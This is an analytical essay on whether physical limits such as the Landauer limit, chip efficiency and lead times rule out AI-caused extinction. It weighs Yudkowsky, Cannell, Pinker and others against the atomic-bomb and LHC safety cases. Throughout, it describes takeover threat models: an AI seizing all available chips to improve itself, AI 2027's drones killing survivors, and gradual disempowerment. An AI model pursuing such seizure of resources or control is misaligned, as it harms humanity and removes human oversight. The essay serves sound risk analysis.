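# Do physical limits on AI rule out human extinction or lesser catastrophes?

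## The argument from physical limits and the terms it uses

The argument from physical limits is that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot cause mass death, and that people can therefore dismiss it as a danger, because any AI, however intelligent, must obey the laws of physics. It is a reply to the warning that AI could cause human extinction. That warning usually concerns superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many people in the field take this warning seriously. In 2024 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", as the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*.

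Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, give the bluntest version of the warning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They reason that developers cannot choose exactly which goals an AI ends up with after training, that a superintelligence would pursue its goals at humanity's expense, and that humans would lose the contest. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists the gaps she saw in this kind of reasoning and describes two ways humans might lose. The AI might destroy humanity quickly, or it might gradually take control of the future as it gathered power and resources. Writers who appeal to physical limits mostly have the quick version in mind.

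Set out in full, their argument has five steps:

1. Every AI is a physical system, and so every AI is subject to hard limits, the bounds that the laws of physics set and that no technology can pass.
2. The scenarios in which AI causes human extinction need an AI that exceeds those limits.
3. Those scenarios are therefore impossible.
4. AI therefore cannot cause mass death.
5. People can therefore dismiss AI as a danger.

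Nobody in the debate disputes step 1. A computer takes up space, uses power and gives off heat, and so would a superintelligence running on computers. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but they place the limits very far above the human brain. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the online supplement to their book, compares transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with the fastest neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. Even if the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. They offer the figure to illustrate what physics allows, not as a forecast.

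Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and it accounts for much of the argument's appeal. If a scenario needs something that physics forbids, we can rule it out without guessing what an AI would want or how fast the technology will improve. The first half of the argument therefore depends on step 2. The second half widens the conclusion from extinction to mass death in step 4, which covers many more possible events, and then to danger of every kind in step 5.

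### What the extinction scenarios need

The case for step 2 begins with a fair complaint from the physicist Shahin Kaveh. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), he observes that extinction scenarios tend to spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then cover the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs". He thinks their writers treat the world as a chessboard. Chess players who face a much stronger opponent can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Kaveh denies that this certainty carries over to a world where someone has to move materials around the globe and keep the preparations secret.

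Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, had attacked the same habit of thought in a 2018 *Popular Science* essay, *We're told to fear robots*, where he mocks the image of an AI with "God-like omniscience and omnipotence". He argues that what he calls a real-life knower can learn about things and people only by dealing with them directly, and has to start afresh in each field. Faster computing does not remove that need, in his view, because knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality. In a 2025 *New York Times* article, partly reproduced in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*, he returned to the theme, saying that there is no "automatic, omniscient, omnipotent solver of every problem".

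Pinker's point would refute the extinction claim if the claim required omnipotence, but its defenders say that it requires much less. Yudkowsky and Soares write that strong superiority "on one or two dimensions" might give an AI a decisive advantage, and they cite the Spanish conquistadors, who had the same kind of brain as the peoples they conquered. Grace's outline of the case for extinction includes the possibility that "highly destructive ideas" lie within reach of minds only slightly better than human ones. Neither remark shows that extinction is feasible. The conquistadors also had horses, steel, local allies and epidemics to help them, and they did not exterminate a species. But if extinction doesn't require omnipotence, a defender of step 2 has to say what a given scenario requires in energy, knowledge, material or time, and then show that this exceeds a hard limit. Showing that some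 imaginable AI would break the laws of physics is not enough.

### Hard limits, engineering limits and delays

Much of the evidence people offer for step 2 concerns obstacles weaker than hard limits. Aircraft speed illustrates the difference. The speed of light, about 1.08 billion kilometres an hour, is a hard limit, but it is more than a million times the cruising speed of an airliner and has never constrained aircraft design. Around 1940, designers faced an engineering limit, which is a bound set by present designs, materials or cost that a new technology might pass. Propellers lose efficiency as the tips of their blades near the speed of sound, and this held the fastest aeroplanes to somewhat over 700 kilometres an hour. Jet and rocket engines passed that limit, and in 1947 a rocket-powered aircraft flew faster than sound. Britain and France agreed to build the supersonic airliner Concorde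 in 1962, and it entered service in 1976. Those fourteen years were a delay, because a supersonic airliner was possible but took time to develop.

Only a hard limit supports the word "impossible" in step 3. An engineering limit supports the weaker claim that nobody can do it with current means, and a delay supports "not yet".

Richard Windsor, an analyst at Edison Investment Research, mixed the three in 2017, in what may be the plainest published version of the argument. AIwire's *Artificial Super-Intelligence* quotes his prediction that it would be "the laws of physics that prevent dystopian predictions from coming true". Forecasts of superintelligence by 2040 assumed that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a given area of silicon, would continue. Windsor expected the doubling to stop at a transistor size of around 5 nanometres, long before a replacement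 for the silicon transistor was ready. By his own account this was an engineering limit, since he was speaking of the transistors then known and allowed that a new form of transistor could get round it. Chipmakers have since moved on to generations that they market as 3 and 2 nanometres, partly by changing the transistor's shape, though these names no longer measure any part of the device. Windsor concluded that the limit would delay superintelligence and that it was too far off to worry about, but he granted that humans would be "in trouble if machines ever become more intelligent than man".

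Pinker's 2018 essay also relies on a delay at one point. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that has just designed a faster chip to run on. The AI still has to get the chip made, and chip factories need a lot of energy, materials from around the world and highly specialised equipment, which take time to assemble. "The real world gets in the way of many digital apocalypses", Pinker concludes. It does, but Naam's example shows only that it would slow an AI down.

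A delay can still defeat a scenario that depends on speed. In some versions of the extinction claim, an AI improves itself from roughly human ability to overwhelming power within days or hours. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, objects that new AI chips have a lead time of months or years. He judges the sudden version "possible but unlikely". His objection has real force against that version but very little against one that unfolds over ten years.

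Cannell also warns against the opposite mistake of treating distance from a hard limit as proof that there is plenty of room for improvement. A car travels at a tiny fraction of the speed of light, but nobody concludes from this that it is badly designed. In a mature technology, almost every improvement in one respect makes something else worse, so an engineering limit may hold for a very long time. A defender of the argument from physical limits can reasonably use engineering limits to estimate how likely a scenario is, but not to show that it is impossible.

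### Extinction and the lesser outcomes

Steps 4 and 5 depend on the difference between outcomes that people often group together under words like "doom". Extinction is the death of every human being. An example is the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 and that Pinker (2026) quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. In it, an AI kills most of humanity in 2030, and its drones then kill the survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. If the drones spared even a few thousand people, the outcome would not be extinction.

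A global catastrophe is a disaster that does serious harm worldwide, such as killing a tenth of humanity, whether or not anyone survives. A nuclear war on that scale would kill more than 800 million people and leave more than seven billion alive. Civilisational collapse is the loss, across most of the world, of the states, trade and industry that sustain the present population. Survivors might farm by hand because power grids, shipping lines and fertiliser plants have stopped and no government can restart them. Disempowerment is humanity's loss of meaningful influence over its own future, and it need not kill anyone. People might live in comfort while AI systems ran companies, armies and ministries, but be unable to regain control by voting or striking.

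An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even if it came to power without bloodshed. A collapse from which people recovered in three centuries would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because it would not be permanent. It might still be a risk factor, meaning something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without being one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same distinction, and its three extreme endpoints are extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment.

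They also explain why extinction needs an argument of its own. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, and some could probably adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction must therefore show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and evidence that AI could do severe damage does not show this. The gap between severe damage and extinction also counts against step 4, because proving that no AI could kill eight billion people would not prove that no AI could kill 800 million. Such a proof would not be enough to dismiss the survey that Alexander cites either, because the survey question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment.

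Few of the writers who argue from limits go as far as step 4. The closest is a personal essay, *Why AGI Will Not directly lead to the destruction of greater than 5% of the human population* (2023). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) Its main reason is that the most lethal schemes would require a lot of experimental research, which intelligence cannot replace. Five per cent of humanity is about 400 million people, several times the death toll of the Second World War, so the essay's conclusion does not rule out the worst disaster in recorded history.

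Others reject step 4 outright. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023), four AI researchers writing in the magazine *Noema*, call extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely, in part because of the "many physical limits and constraints" it would face. They also describe "massive death from misuse" of much less capable AI as a real possibility, and extinction itself as "not an impossibility". They want governments to attend first to harms such as mass surveillance and the military misuse of AI. Michael Vermeer, who studied the question at the research organisation RAND, likewise argues in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that extinction would be hard to bring about.

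No one in this group relies more on physics than Cannell. He holds that the brain already computes about as efficiently as practical hardware can, and that the story of an AI wiping out humanity with molecular machines fails for related reasons. But in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he writes that an AGI "could still kill much of humanity" by other means, though he expects people to be very hard to kill. He adds, "I am not arguing that AGI is not a threat." If AI does cause extinction, he expects it to happen slowly as machines out-compete people economically, which would not require exceeding any physical limit.

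Hardly any of these writers defend step 5. Windsor comes closest, but he dismissed the danger only because he thought it was distant. Kaveh says his essay is not an argument for speeding up AI. Pinker objects to the extinction scenarios partly because of limits, but he also denies that an intelligent machine would want to dominate anyone. In 2018 he declined to promise that no cataclysm would ever come, and a subheading in his later *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) begins "The dangers of AI are real".

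Some writers treat the limits as a reason for precaution. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of these. It concludes that humans should make sure they keep control of the physical world, because an AI's dependence on people protects them only while that dependence lasts.

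## When a physical limit does rule out a disaster

Physicists have more than once examined whether people might accidentally destroy the world in a particular way and concluded that the laws of physics prevent it. The two best-known cases concern the first atomic bombs and the Large Hadron Collider. In both cases, physicists argued that the disaster needs more of something than is available, so it will not happen. People who argue that physical limits rule out an AI disaster claim to be reasoning in the same way.

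### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues at a meeting in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The explosion would heat the air around it, perhaps enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse with one another. If the energy released by this fusion heated the neighbouring air enough to fuse its nitrogen too, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount that Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theory division at Los Alamos, estimated before the first test in July 1945 that the chance was very low. But nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists could not rule it out.

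Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full calculation in a secret report in 1946. They compared how fast hot air gains and loses energy. It gains energy when its nitrogen nuclei fuse, and loses energy when its electrons give off X-rays, which escape because the surrounding air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. They called the loss divided by the gain the "safety factor", so the reaction dies out if the safety factor is above 1.

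They did not know the true rate of fusion, so they assumed the worst. They treated the whole cross-section of a nitrogen nucleus as a target for fusion, and they credited every fusion with the most energy the reaction could plausibly supply. The energy loss still exceeded the gain at every temperature. The ratio of loss to gain, or safety factor, was in the thousands at lower temperatures and fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees.

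No bomb could heat enough air to the temperature at which the safety margin is as thin as a factor of 1.6. The most energetic products of the fusion travel about 57 metres before they stop, so they would escape from a much smaller ball of hot air and carry its energy away. To heat a ball of air with a 57-metre radius to that temperature, a bomb would have to split about 1.5 million kilograms of material, even if all its energy went into heating the air. The report estimated that 1 per cent or less of the energy would do so. The first bomb split roughly one kilogram, so it fell short by a factor of more than 100 million.

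Bethe (1946) reached the same conclusion in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by comparing a bomb with a star. A bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. Even there, the main nuclear reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel, which makes them at least 10^14 times too slow for an explosion. A star also stays hot because its radiation can hardly escape, whereas a fireball is small and soon loses its heat.

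Later evidence widened the safety margin. Wiescher and Langanke describe how physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rates in the 1950s and found them lower than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as the first test, and the air did not ignite. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory found that igniting an ocean would require water with about twenty times its actual share of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

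The calculation was sound, but it covered only one disaster. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. Bethe ended his article by warning of the "immeasurably greater danger" of atomic war.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Under some speculative theories, space has extra dimensions and gravity becomes very strong at tiny distances. If so, the collisions might create microscopic black holes. Physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed this. If it didn't evaporate, it might settle inside the Earth and consume it.

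The simplest reply is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have long been striking the Earth without destroying it. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes. For all the stars in the visible universe, the figure is about 10^31 programmes.

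This reply has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would keep much of the ray's speed and, if it had no electric charge, could fly straight through the Earth. Two protons that collide head-on in a collider might produce a black hole slow enough to stay inside the Earth. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, closed the gap by considering denser bodies. A white dwarf, the remnant of a burnt-out star, can have the mass of the Sun in a ball about the size of the Earth, and would stop even a fast black hole.

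Giddings and Mangano's answer depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong, extra-dimensional form to the ordinary kind. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth before the Sun burned out. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible distance. Where numbers were uncertain, Giddings and Mangano chose values that weakened their case, assuming the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in white dwarfs.

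For the LHC to be dangerous, black holes would have to form, fail to evaporate and lose their electric charge. Charged ones are ruled out because the Earth and the Sun would have stopped them long ago, and both are still here. The white dwarf argument is needed only if all three conditions are met. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, points out that the official safety case of 2003 relied on evaporation, while the 2008 argument ultimately relied on eight white dwarfs. The later argument is much stronger, but CERN's reviewers had already declared the machine safe based on the earlier one.

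### What an argument about AI would have to show

The two cases suggest a test for any argument that a disaster is physically impossible:

- It specifies the mechanism by which the disaster would happen.
- It identifies a quantity that must pass some threshold for the mechanism to work.
- It shows that the quantity falls far short, even with every doubtful number chosen to favour the disaster.
- It closes off the other routes to the same disaster.

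An argument about AI can meet the first three conditions when it targets a particular scenario. Suppose the scenario requires a single computer to direct machines on the opposite side of the Earth and see their responses within a hundredth of a second. That is impossible, because light takes about four hundredths of a second to cross the Earth one way, even in a straight line through the middle. But this limit doesn't rule out a scenario in which the AI places a second copy of itself on the far side or makes a plan that tolerates the delay.

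The fourth condition is by far the hardest to meet. "AI causes extinction" names an outcome that could come about in many ways, whereas "nitrogen fusion spreads through the air" names a mechanism. An electrician who proves that the wiring cannot overheat has ruled out one cause of a house fire, but not others, such as the stove. The Los Alamos physicists could list the possible reactions because air contains only a few common kinds of nuclei, but nobody has a comparable list of the things a superintelligence might do. Even after going through those reactions, including ones with hydrogen in steam from the oceans, the physicists left open "some other less simple mode of burning".

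In the collider case, physicists could also appeal to a long record of similar events, which we don't have for superintelligence. Cosmic rays have produced collisions of the relevant energy for billions of years, so the survival of planets and stars is evidence against even dangers that no one has imagined, as long as those dangers don't depend on speed.

However, a single argument can sometimes rule out many routes. Nobody has to study each new design for a perpetual-motion machine, because all of them would violate the conservation of energy. Someone arguing that physical limits rule out extinction could look for a requirement that every route to extinction shares. The best candidate comes from the definition of extinction, since any method would have to reach every human being. An argument built on this requirement would not need to rebut each route separately, but it would still have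 to show that reaching everyone exceeds a hard limit.

Arguments of this kind also need checking whenever the technology changes. Bethe wrote that any improved bomb would need its own detailed study before a test. When physicists proposed a collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) re-examined the black-hole problem in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*. Cannell compares his argument against a sudden AI takeover to a calculation for one upcoming bomb test, and accepts that it too would need rechecking if the technology changed.

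### The chance that the argument is flawed

Even an argument that seems to pass the test may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters. When experts calculate that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion, they give its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement "the argument is sound". Then:

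P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The total risk is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose that an argument rules out extinction by AI completely, so that P(X|A) is zero. Someone trusts the argument at 95 per cent and thinks that, if it is flawed, the risk of extinction is 5 per cent. The total is:

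P(X) = 0 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

The remaining risk is 0.25 per cent, or one in 400, and all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The argument still cuts the risk to a twentieth of the original 5 per cent. But with eight billion people alive, a one-in-400 risk of extinction equals an expected loss of 20 million lives, which is too many to ignore.

To gauge how often careful arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on retractions, that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be withdrawn if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. They treat this as a minimum, because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because physicists of his day did not know about radioactivity.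 In 1954 an American bomb test called Castle Bravo released 15 megatons, although its designers had predicted between 4 and 8. The designers worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had concluded eight years earlier that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. They understood the theory, but their model left out the process that supplied most of the energy.

The theory behind the argument from physical limits, including the limit set by the speed of light, is about as secure as any in science. The doubtful part is the model, which is the claim in step 2 that extinction needs an AI to exceed a hard limit. Certainty about physics does not make that claim certain. Much of the published evidence for it concerns engineering limits and delays, so a trust of 95 per cent is generous.

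Extremely small probabilities deserve the same suspicion. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the LHC would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable, so such a figure can only describe the risk assuming the physics is right. Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, and they praise the layered case for the LHC for doing this. If two independent arguments each have a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 400. In the example above, a second argument would reduce the remaining risk from 0.25 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. The gain disappears if both arguments depend on the same mistaken assumption.

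One objection is that this reasoning can justify worrying about any disaster, however unlikely. No argument is certain, so P(not A) never reaches zero, and a terrible enough outcome will make even a tiny risk look intolerable. By this logic, we might hesitate to drop a pencil in case it ended the world. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so vast that paying seems wise, even though you hardly believe him.

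Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects a falling pencil with the end of the world, and that not dropping it is just as likely to be fatal, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies the principle that a large enough harm deserves attention even at a low probability. It replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny".

Both replies depend on evidence for P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed. Someone who picks 5 per cent only because extinction is frightening learns nothing from the resulting 0.25 per cent. With real evidence, the formula can show that a risk is too small to worry about. After the fusion measurements and the 50-megaton test, the probability that a bomb could ignite the air is that small, though not exactly zero. For AI, the evidence is weaker and gives some reason to worry. In the survey by Grace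 and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. This is opinion, and it covers more than extinction. If someone nevertheless used 10 per cent in place of 5, the total in the example would double to 0.5 per cent. A sceptic can fairly say that the researchers are mistaken, but has to support this with claims about what goals AI systems would have and how quickly they will improve, which the appeal to physics was supposed to make unnecessary.

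### Adding up vague routes

People who fear extinction can make the opposite mistake. One commenter on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, an essay replying to Cannell, argues that "doom is disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, and adds, "It only takes one loophole." The logic is correct. Ten independent routes with a 1 per cent chance each give a total chance of nearly 10 per cent. But each 1 per cent estimate has to be justified, and a long list of routes can seem threatening even when nobody has shown that any of them works.

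In the same discussion, another commenter had listed several ways for an AI to gain far more computing power, including growing large masses of brain tissue and "somehow" computing with them. Cannell replied with this complaint, saying that the idea was very far from practical use and that much depended on the "somehow". A word like that can stand for several steps, any of which might fail. If a route needs five independent steps and each has a one in ten chance of working, the route has a one in 100,000 chance, and the chance that at least one of ten such routes works is about one in 10,000.

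The routes may also share a step. If all ten require the AI to build its own chip factories without anyone noticing, they are not independent, and one good argument that it couldn't do this would rule them all out.

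## Limits on computing: energy, heat and chips

All scenarios in which a superintelligence kills everyone require the AI to do a great deal of computing. If physics stopped any computer from thinking much better than a person, it would rule out all of them. Physics does set a minimum energy for one very common step in computing, and some engineers have argued that brains or computer chips are already close to the best that anyone can build.

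### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer cannot erase information without giving off heat. The Landauer limit is the least heat that erasing one bit can release.

A box with a single gas molecule in it shows where the limit comes from. A partition divides the box into two equal halves, and the molecule's position stores one bit: the left half stands for 0 and the right half for 1. To erase the bit, someone has to get the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. They can take out the partition and slowly push a piston in from the right until the molecule has only the left half to move in. The molecule keeps striking the piston and resists it with a pressure of kT/V. Here V is the volume open to the molecule, T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature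 into energy. Adding up the work over the whole stroke, from the full volume to half of it, gives:

W = kT ln(V ÷ ½V) = kT ln 2

The surroundings keep the box at a constant temperature, so the molecule ends with the same energy it started with. All the work therefore passes into the surroundings as heat.

A better design could not reduce the heat further, because the same figure follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy never falls. A system with N equally likely states has an entropy of k ln N. Erasing an unknown bit reduces its possible states from two to one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2. The surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, so at temperature T they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

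At 300 kelvins, or 27 degrees Celsius, the limit is:

kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

One joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, is therefore enough for at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. Chip physicists often use a smaller unit, the electronvolt, which is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. The limit is about 0.018 electronvolts per erasure.

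Cooling the computer does not avoid this limit. At 3 kelvins each erasure releases a hundredth as much heat as at room temperature, but a refrigerator then has to pump that heat into the warmer surroundings. Even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy to bring the total back to kT ln 2 at the outside temperature.

Ordinary computers erase bits all the time. When a chip adds two eight-bit numbers and keeps only an eight-bit answer, 16 bits go in and 8 come out, so the chip has erased 8 bits.

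### How far chips are from the limit

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill used the Landauer limit to estimate how much chips could improve. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They measured computation in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication.

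Davidson and colleagues start from a limit of about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. An operation on eight-bit numbers turns two numbers into one, which erases 8 bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. They round this to 10 erasures per operation, so one joule could power 3 × 10^19 operations. Chips in 2025 managed about 10^13 operations per joule, so the limit is about 3 million times higher, or some 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

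Nobody knows how to build such a chip. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the efficiency of present chip designs could still rise about 200-fold, a little over two orders of magnitude. Gains beyond that would need new technology.

Besides improving chips, developers can increase AI's computing power by building more chips and writing better software. Davidson and colleagues measure all three in "effective compute", which counts halving the operations a program needs as equivalent to doubling the hardware.

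| Source of growth | Estimated room, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 13 |
| Better chips, present designs | about 2 |
| Better chips, up to the Landauer limit | about 6 in all |
| More chips, powered by energy collected on Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, powered by the Sun's whole output | about 9 more |

The software estimate starts by comparing AI with the human brain. Davidson and colleagues put a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 operations and guessed that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10^29. If an operation in each is equally useful, the model learns about 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so matching the brain would gain five orders of magnitude. The estimate adds another 4 to 12 because the brain isn't the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they take in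 is poor material, and evolution had to build brains out of living cells. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

For chip production, Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. That share might rise 100-fold, and solar power on Earth might raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold, even allowing for heat. Together, these would be a 300,000-fold increase. With Earth-based energy, chip production and the other two sources of growth add up to about 24 orders of magnitude.

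Davidson and colleagues call their work a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They set aside human constraints such as regulation, and they expect that diminishing returns could slow progress long before any physical limit does. The software figure is the largest and the least certain. Its range spans a factor of 100 million, and it depends on comparing operations in a brain with operations in a chip, which nobody knows how to do exactly. The chip figure has a firmer basis in physics, but it counts only the bits erased in the arithmetic and leaves out the energy needed to fetch the numbers from memory.

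The estimate weakens the argument from physical limits even if it is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Anyone arguing that extinction requires an AI to break the Landauer limit has to show that it requires thousands of times more computing per joule than chips now deliver. No writer who appeals to physics has shown this.

### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can compute without erasing any. Suppose a circuit takes in two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, so some information about the inputs is lost. A reversible circuit keeps enough extra bits that the inputs can be worked out from the outputs. It loses no information, so the second law of thermodynamics does not require it to give off heat.

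The extra bits would soon fill the memory, and erasing them would release the heat that keeping them had avoided. In 1973 Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett described a solution. The computer finishes its calculation, copies the answer to a fresh part of the memory and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns its working memory to its original blank state. Only the answers accumulate, and they can be short even when the calculations are enormous.

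Reversible computing has serious drawbacks in practice. Losses from electrical resistance grow with speed, so a reversible computer saves energy only if it runs slowly. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell adds that reversible circuits are larger, more complex and more sensitive to noise than ordinary ones, and that engineers have not worked out how to synchronize their parts. He described the field in 2023 as little more than one researcher and some graduate students. Reversible computing may never be practical, but that would be an engineering limit. The Landauer limit sets a physical minimum on the energy needed to erase information, and physicists know of no comparable minimum for computation itself.

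### Whether the brain is already near the limit

If Cannell is right that the brain is already about as efficient as practical hardware can be, an AI has little to gain from better hardware, which makes a sudden leap in ability less likely. Yudkowsky had argued in 2021 that the brain is very inefficient, because a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of its fibres before it can fire again. He put the brain's computing at about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit.

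Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses, the junctions between neurons, perform about 10^14 operations a second on about 10 watts, or 10^-13 joules (some 600,000 electronvolts) per operation. A computer a million times more efficient would use less than one electronvolt per operation. That is well above the bare Landauer limit of 0.018 electronvolts, but Cannell argues that no conventional computer could do a synapse's work with so little energy.

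One reason is that random heat motion flips bits that hold too little energy. A bit held with 0.02 electronvolts is wrong almost half the time, and Cannell puts the practical minimum at around 1 electronvolt. A synapse also does more than a switch, because it multiplies and adds graded signals. These signals consist of many separate particles, and Cannell estimates that such an operation needs about 6,000 electronvolts to be as precise as an eight-bit multiplication. That alone brings the brain to within a factor of 100 of the minimum. He expects wiring to use most of the energy anyway, because signals lose energy as they travel along ordinary wires and nerve fibres.

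If better hardware is out of reach in the short run, an AI that wanted to improve itself quickly would need more chips or better software. Cannell estimated in 2023 that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which could together perform about 10^26 operations a day. He thought training a human-level AI would take between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, and assumed that each further level of ability would take ten times as many. On these assumptions, an AI that seized all these chips could not get one level above human ability in a week if the higher figure is right, but might climb three levels if the lower one is. Cannell also argues that researchers are unlikely to find a drastically better software method, because evolution and human researchers have both arrived at neural networks. Hardware limits what better software can do. For example, programmers long ago got everything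 they could out of the Atari consoles of the 1970s, which will never run a modern game engine.

A blogger who writes as DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that none of Cannell's extra costs comes from thermodynamics:

- **Reliability.** A reliable bit needs more energy to hold it, but a circuit can recover most of this energy when it erases the bit. It has to lose only kT ln 2.
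- **Analogue signals.** No law of physics makes a computer use graded signals. A digital multiplication of two eight-bit numbers has a minimum cost of less than 0.32 electronvolts, which is 16 bits at about 0.02 each.
- **Wiring.** Moving a bit has no minimum cost. A hard drive that drifts through space carries its data any distance for nothing.

At 0.32 electronvolts per operation, the brain uses about two million times the minimum, which is within a factor of four of Yudkowsky's estimate.

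DaemonicSigil mainly objected that Cannell had presented engineering limits as thermodynamic ones. Cannell had acknowledged that signals could travel by light or through superconductors without these losses, but he dismissed optical parts as too bulky for the short links on a chip and superconductors as impractical. He may be right about both, but then the brain is hard to beat because engineering is difficult, and a future inventor might make one of these methods work or find another. The distinction matters because people who know some physics treat a claim that rests on thermodynamics as almost proven.

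Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers. These lose all the energy of a bit when they erase it, a claim he supported by citing Landauer and three later analyses. He considers a circuit that recovers the energy to be a reversible computer, which his claim doesn't cover. When a commenter objected that his shorthand misled people, he called the criticism "fair" and said he should at least write "limits for conventional computation". But he said he didn't need a stronger claim, because he was arguing against a scenario in which an AI improves itself within days on ordinary chips.

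DaemonicSigil is right about the physics, but Cannell's narrower claim still holds for hardware. An AI cannot redesign and replace the world's chips in a few days, so improvement at that speed would have to come mostly from software. Cannell admits that his argument about software is "softer and less quantitative".

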